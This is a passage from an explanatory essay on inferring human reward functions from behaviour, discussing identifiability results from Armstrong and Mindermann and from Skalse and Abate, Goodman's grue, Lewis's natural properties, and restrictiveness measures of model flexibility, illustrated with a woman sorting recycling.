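Or she may answer strategically. If two people share a robot that adds up their reward functions, each gets more of what they want by exaggerating how much they care.

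### Where she wants the packaging to go

Under the belief-compensated rival, the woman wants her packaging in landfill and thinks that sorting gets it there. The rival therefore predicts that she will usually say "landfill" when asked whether she would rather the packaging were recycled or in landfill. At β = 1, she gives the answer that matches her preference 73% of the time under either hypothesis. If she answers "recycled" seven times out of ten, the odds in favour of the sensible hypothesis rise by a factor of about 55.

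The rival hypothesis still fits her answers if she is lying about what she wants or has the two words the wrong way round. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner needs no such extra assumption, because giving an answer is also an action, and an agent that avoids reward in everything it does will give the answers it likes least. Asking her questions excludes these hypotheses only if the learner assumes that she is sincere and understands what she is saying.

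A proxy lets the onlooker test her beliefs without asking what she wants. Suppose she watches the driver toss a coin to decide which of two lorries will collect her sorted bag. She thinks lorry A's crew is more careful. If she values recycling, she believes that a sorted bag gets recycled 96% of the time in lorry A and 84% in lorry B. Under the rival hypothesis, she believes that it goes to landfill at those same rates. After the lorry has left, the onlooker offers her bets on which one it was, some that count only if the bag was recycled and others only if it went to landfill.

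| | Chance of lorry A if the bag was recycled | Chance of lorry A if it went to landfill | Implied chance of recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values recycling | 53% | 20% | 90% |
| Belief-compensated rival | 20% | 53% | 10% |

The last column uses the same equation as the drug trial. If her bets match the first row, she thinks that sorting usually leads to recycling. The onlooker should repeat the test with a mixed bag, since she might think that mixed rubbish gets recycled even more often. If she thinks mixed rubbish rarely gets recycled, he can conclude from her habit of sorting that she wants the packaging recycled, provided she cares where it ends up.

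The main restriction here is that she doesn't care which lorry took the bag once she knows what happened to it. This alone excludes neither hypothesis, but combined with her bets it excludes the rival. To keep the rival, the onlooker would have to reject the restriction and suppose that a pound is worth 4.6 times as much to her when a recycled bag went in lorry A as when it went in lorry B, and the reverse for a bag sent to landfill.

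He could also suppose that she doesn't trust the coin. A woman who believed that nine in ten sorted bags go to landfill could make the same bets as someone who values recycling, if she secretly thought that lorry A came only 23% of the time. Letting her toss the coin herself would make it harder to believe that she distrusts it.

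## Preferring simple or natural reward functions

Most of the restrictions so far specify something that mustn't affect a person's rewards, such as the date, the action or the lorry that took the bag. In everyday life people manage without listing such things. They dismiss the idea that a woman wants to recycle for exactly sixty days, because that would be an odd thing to want. A learner could do the same by preferring simple or natural reward functions to contrived ones, if someone could define "simple" or "natural".

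### How much error a behavioural model tolerates

Contrived reward functions do the most damage when the learner is slightly wrong about how people turn rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate define exactly how much of this error a behavioural model can tolerate. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the one that really describes the person, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. Then f is *ε-robust to misspecification with g* on a given reward class if, for any R₁ and R₂ in the class,

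$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad\text{implies}\quad d(R_1,R_2) \le \epsilon.$$

R₂ is the person's true reward function, R₁ is any function the learner might infer from her behaviour, and d is the distance between them. The learner's error is therefore at most ε. The definition also requires that the error stay within ε when the model is right, and that f can explain every policy g produces. f and g must also differ somewhere, or there would be no misspecification.

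The distance, called STARC, runs from 0 to 1. The first step in computing it is to replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. The second is to scale the result to length 1. The distance is half the gap between the two scaled functions. Suppose the woman's kitchen is always the same, and she gets 3 for sorting and 1 for mixing. Only the difference between these rewards matters, so the smallest equivalent rewards are 1 and −1, which scale to 0.71 and −0.71. Someone who gets 0 for sorting and 5 for mixing ends up with −0.71 and 0.71. The gap is 2, so the distance is 1. A distance of 1 always means that two functions rank policies in opposite orders. A person who doesn't care about anything is at distance 0.5 from everyone who does. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had only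 distinguished equivalent functions from non-equivalent ones, so a small error counted the same as a large one.

The condition covers every pair of functions in the class, so a single contrived pair can make robustness fail, even if the learner would be right about almost everyone.

Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy tolerate only errors in which the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. A wrong β is such an error, because it only rescales the rewards.

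Small errors in the observed policy can be much more harmful. If sorting is worth 0.01 more to the woman than mixing, then at β = 1 she sorts 50.25% of the time, while a woman with the opposite preference sorts 49.75%. An observer whose figures are off by half a percentage point can confuse the two, although their reward functions are at distance 1. Requiring every reward function to have some minimum size, on the grounds that nobody cares so little, does not prevent this. The first woman could have rewards of 1.01 for sorting and 1 for mixing, and the second could have rewards of 1 and 1.01, which are just as large and produce the same behaviour as before. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, as long as the class contains every reward function of some fixed size.

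The same problem arises if the learner is even slightly wrong about the woman's discount factor or the transition probabilities, because no guarantee better than 0.5 is then possible.

### Smaller reward classes

In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate consider whether extra assumptions would restore these guarantees. A better rule for choosing among reward functions that fit the data doesn't help much. Two people who behave identically give the learner the same data, so under any rule the learner infers the same function for both, and it is wrong about at least one of them if they want very different things. Assuming that the person's true reward function is an ordinary one also does little, because even an ordinary function has contrived equivalents that fail once the discount factor or the dynamics change.

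The class has to limit both the reward functions people have and the ones the learner can infer, so that neither includes contrived functions. Any robustness that holds for all reward functions also holds in a smaller class, because there are fewer pairs to check. Some failures also disappear. For example, two reward functions can't differ by redistribution alone if rewards don't depend on the next environment state, and no two differ by shaping if each function rewards only a single transition.

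Requiring reward functions to ignore the next environment state rules out fewer of them than it seems to, because an action's reward can still include its average shaping bonus, as in the locked door example. Requiring them to reward only a single transition rules out nearly everyone's true reward function, because few people care about only one possible event.

Removing the known counterexamples also doesn't prove that a model is robust. For a Boltzmann-rational person, a mistake about the dynamics leaves the inferred ranking of policies intact only if, for every function in the class, the mistake looks exactly like a wrong β. This condition is demanding, because a wrong β can make a preference look stronger or weaker but can't reverse it. For the woman with the blocked drains, emptying the bin is now worse than leaving it by 0.275, but a learner that assumes the drains work would predict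 that it is better by 0.4.

Limits on a reward function's form don't exclude the context-split rival. If the environment state includes the date, the rival is an ordinary function of that state and the action.

Skalse and Abate suggest a class of functions with low complexity, or of sparse functions, which are zero almost everywhere. The learner would then probably be within ε of the truth, provided that

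- the person's true function is probably in the class,
- the learner chooses from the class whenever something in it fits,
- the behavioural model is ε-robust on the class.

They leave the last condition unproved, and the counterexamples above suggest that low complexity won't be enough. Preferring mixing by 0.01 is exactly as simple as preferring sorting by 0.01. In the two-state example, a potential of 1,000 made a system with a slightly different discount factor leave the state the person liked, and that number takes only about ten bits to write down. To exclude such pairs, the class would need a minimum on how much people care about their choices and a maximum on rewards that cancel out. Very simple reward functions can break these limits on size.

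### Every policy has a simple bad explanation

Preferring simple reward functions has a more basic problem if the learner doesn't know the behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows everything a person would do, and wants to split her policy into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function is compatible with her policy, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever reward function it is given.

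A robot can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Suppose the best policy under a reward function R earns D more than the worst. Since −R reverses the order of policies, a policy's shortfall from the best under R and its shortfall under −R always add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. A robot that doesn't know whether the woman wants recycling or landfill could sort every other bag, but its shortfall would be half the maximum whichever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues.

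Researchers usually escape results of this kind by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more likely. The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length K of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, and the action-rewarding rival shows why. Let π be the woman's policy. The rival's reward function R_π gives 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and its planner p_g just picks the action with the highest immediate reward. For any planner p and reward function R that produce π,

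$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

The first step holds because a program that outputs her policy needs only a short addition, of length c₁, to reward whatever the policy does. The second holds because a program that outputs p and R needs only the instruction "apply p to R", of length c₂, to output her policy.

Suppose the true explanation involves her love of recycling, her beliefs about the depot and her habit of making mistakes when tired. The rival's program can include all of this, compute what she would do, then discard the explanation and assign a reward of 1 to that action. This takes only a few extra lines however complicated she is, so the rival is always among the simplest explanations.

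The same argument applies to a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward function of zero. Describing the reversed pair, a planner that avoids reward and the reward function −R, takes only two more minus signs than describing the true pair.

So far the rival is at most slightly longer than the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the truth is longer, because it specifies which of the person's actions are mistakes, and her policy doesn't include that information. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to state the size of this bias for each product. If these details add 50 bits, and every extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, the rival starts out about a million billion times more likely than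 the truth. No observation can change those odds, because both hypotheses predict everything she does.

The evidence offered for the conjecture is that people disagree about what counts as irrational even when they agree about what someone did. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in a 1984 study. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This suggests that a judgement of irrationality contains information beyond the behaviour itself. It might also mean that there is sometimes no single true pair.

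### Ways around the result

The theorem depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the true planner and reward function, which would make the true pair the simplest hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that a reasonable language can express basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner or negating a function. This seems fair, since designing such an exceptional language requires already knowing the true pair.

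*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, contrasts preferences with physical theories that make identical predictions. Choosing between such theories makes no practical difference, but choosing between preferences can, because a robot may act on the ones it infers.

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. A learner could be given some of them. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward function in separate steps, and one version started from a planner close to noisy rationality. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

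The most common assumption is a fixed planner, such as Boltzmann rationality, which rules out the reversed planner. Simplicity then becomes more useful. Suppose the learner sees the woman in thirty kitchens where the recycling container is on the left or the right at random, and she always finds it. A function that rewards her for using particular containers needs thirty bits to list their positions, while "1 if the packaging is recycled" stays the same length. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the list is about a billion times less likely.

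The rival reward function, which rewards actions, doesn't need the list if it rewards whatever someone who shared her beliefs and wanted things recycled would do. A robot with this function would mostly do what she wants, but it would also copy her mistakes about containers. Assuming a particular planner also brings back the earlier problem, because a slightly wrong planner can lead to a very wrong reward function.

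### Grue

Length is a poor test of simplicity, although by that test the context-split rival seems easier to rule out, because "sort until day sixty, then mix" is longer than "sort". The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is *grue* if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

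"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered by defining "bleen" in the same way with the colours swapped. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen".

The same reversal applies to programs. If the clause about day sixty adds twenty bits in an ordinary language, the rival hypothesis starts out about a million times less likely than the sensible one. In a language whose basic actions switch on day sixty, it starts out about a million times more likely. A hypothesis's shortest programs in two languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between them, so a learner with the odd language will eventually catch up if evidence keeps arriving. It would expect the woman to mix on day sixty-one, see her sort, and drop the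 rival hypothesis. A forecaster can tolerate a few such mistakes, but a robot that takes over the chore on day sixty-one can't learn from her this way, because she is no longer doing it.

Goodman's own solution was to favour words that people have often used in successful predictions. He called these words *entrenched*, and they include "green" but not "grue". This works for colours and probably for dates, but it depends on which words people happen to have used, and it doesn't explain why those words should match what any particular person wants.

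### Natural properties

David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that things which share them really resemble each other. On his view, green things resemble each other more than grue things do, whatever language anyone speaks.

Lewis applied this to the interpretation of minds. He saw that an interpreter can change the beliefs and desires he attributes to someone in ways that compensate for each other, so that they still fit her behaviour. He therefore favoured interpretations on which she believes and wants fairly natural things. For example, we should assume that someone wants a long life, rather than that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks.

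Broome's requirements of indifference either allow a distinction or forbid it. But naturalness comes in degrees, so a learner could treat unnatural distinctions as less likely without ruling them out. Given strong evidence, it could then infer that a woman rests on the sabbath.

It is hard to say what counts as natural. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. By this standard, "recycled" is very unnatural, since its definition would have to cover factories, materials and human purposes. "Increases the mass in the left-hand container" is far more natural, so a learner that used Lewis's standard could infer that the woman wants the left-hand container to be heavy.

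People also care about things that are natural only from a human point of view, such as money, birthdays and national borders. A standard based on human interests would handle these better, but it would need an account of those interests, which is much of what the learner is trying to find out.

On the belief-compensated rival interpretation, the woman wants her packaging in landfill but has the containers the wrong way round. Naturalness doesn't exclude this, because landfill is as natural a thing to want as recycling. Lewis's other principle for such cases is that an interpreter should attribute beliefs that make sense given the person's evidence, and desires that a person like her might reasonably have. This principle counts against the rival, but it is also the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

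### Measuring flexibility

Economists worry that a model may fit the data well only because it could have fitted anything. To correct for this, Reinhard Selten proposed an index in 1991 that takes the share of observed cases a model fits and subtracts the share of all possible cases it would fit.

A simple example uses the 24 possible patterns of choice among three options. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of people choose as if they had a single ranking, and that the choices of 90% fit the model with two criteria in a fixed order.

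| Model | Share of people who fit | Share of possible patterns that fit | Selten's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single ranking | 0.70 | 6/24 = 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Two criteria in a fixed order | 0.90 | 12/24 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| At most two rankings | 1.00 | 24/24 = 1.00 | 0 |

The last model fits everyone and scores nothing, because it rules nothing out.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang point out in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* that counting the data sets a model fits exactly can mislead. Suppose a data set consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. One model requires the second number to be larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible data sets into a chessboard grid and allows only the black cells. Each model exactly fits half of the possible data sets, but the second always allows a data set close to the observed one.

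Their alternative, *restrictiveness*, uses approximate fit. The analyst chooses an *eligible set* of data that could conceivably occur, draws synthetic data sets f from it at random, and fits the model M to each one:

$$r = \frac{\text{average of } d(M,f)}{\text{average of } d(\text{baseline},f)}.$$

Here d(M, f) is the model's error with its best parameters, and the baseline is a crude prediction that any sensible model should beat. A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1. In the example, the first model scores about 0.30 and the chessboard about 0.02.

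Fudenberg and his co-authors applied the measure to two theories of how people value gambles, using the amounts of money that 179 people considered as good as each of 25 lotteries. In *cumulative prospect theory*, people can distort probabilities as well as the value of money. The version tested has three parameters. *Disappointment aversion* has two parameters and describes people who dislike results worse than the lottery's value to them. The baseline valued each lottery at its average payout. The eligible set contained every way of valuing the lotteries that placed each one between its two prizes and never favoured a plainly worse lottery.

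| Theory | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

*Completeness* is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a theory achieves on real data. Prospect theory looks far better on this measure, but part of its success comes from flexibility, since it would also have fitted most of the synthetic data well. The same method can be used to evaluate a single parameter. The parameter that controls the curvature of the probability distortion improved the fit a lot for the flexibility it added, while another parameter added plenty of flexibility but hardly improved the fit.

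They think we should prefer the more restrictive of two models that fit equally well, because a very flexible model may fit by learning quirks of one setting that don't carry over to the next. They cite a study in which black-box models transferred worse than economic ones. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) extends the measure to black-box prediction methods, including language models. In its simulated markets, more elaborate economic models fitted products' market shares better than a simple one did, but were no better at inferring how buyers would respond to a change in price. Value learning also has to make that kind of prediction.

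### Scoring the context-split rival

Scores depend heavily on the eligible set. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) limits its synthetic data to reasonable choices, because otherwise any model that meets some basic requirements could look restrictive. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) proves that in the extreme case where the synthetic data are close to independent coin flips, and error depends on the correlation between predictions and data, the score of every falsifiable model approaches the maximum.

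We can compare three reward classes for the woman in the kitchen. In the first, the date makes no difference. The second adds the context-split functions, which reverse her preference after day sixty. The third allows a separate reward for each date. She is Boltzmann-rational, and a data set gives her probability of sorting on each evening. The error is the mean squared difference between these probabilities and the predicted ones, and the baseline predicts one half every evening.

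| Reward class | 60 filmed evenings, a random probability for each | 120 evenings, a random probability for each | 120 evenings, one random probability for each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date makes no difference | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.5 |
| Context-split functions added | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.125 |
| A separate reward for each date | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two classes get the same score on the filmed evenings because the context-split functions differ from ordinary ones only after the film ends, so they add no flexibility during it. To detect them, an economist has to include evenings that nobody has observed.

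Including those evenings makes little difference if the synthetic data are random from day to day, since neither class can fit such noise. The last column assumes that a person has steady habits which may change once, after day sixty. If her probabilities of sorting in the two halves are a and b, the best prediction in the first class is their average throughout. Its squared error is (a − b)²/4, which averages 1/24, half of the baseline's 1/12. The second class can also predict some probability q in the first half and 1 − q in the second. Choosing the better of the two predictions reduces the average error to 1/96. The added functions therefore lower the score from 0.5 to 0.125 without improving the fit to the film, which is a good reason to leave them out.

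Another way to test a model's flexibility is to shuffle the real data. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) randomly reassigns people's choices to the wrong menus and measures how well a model can fit the result. This test wouldn't work on the film, because she sorted on all sixty evenings, so shuffling her choices would leave the data unchanged.

Restrictiveness also can't show which of two equally flexible classes is gerrymandered. Suppose a fourth class contains only context-split functions, so that everyone's preference reverses after day sixty. It scores 0.992 and 0.5 on the 120 evenings, the same as the class in which the date makes no difference. The scores match because swapping sorting and mixing in the second half turns each class into the other and leaves the synthetic data equally likely. Only real data from after day sixty could separate the two classes, and the film ends on day sixty.
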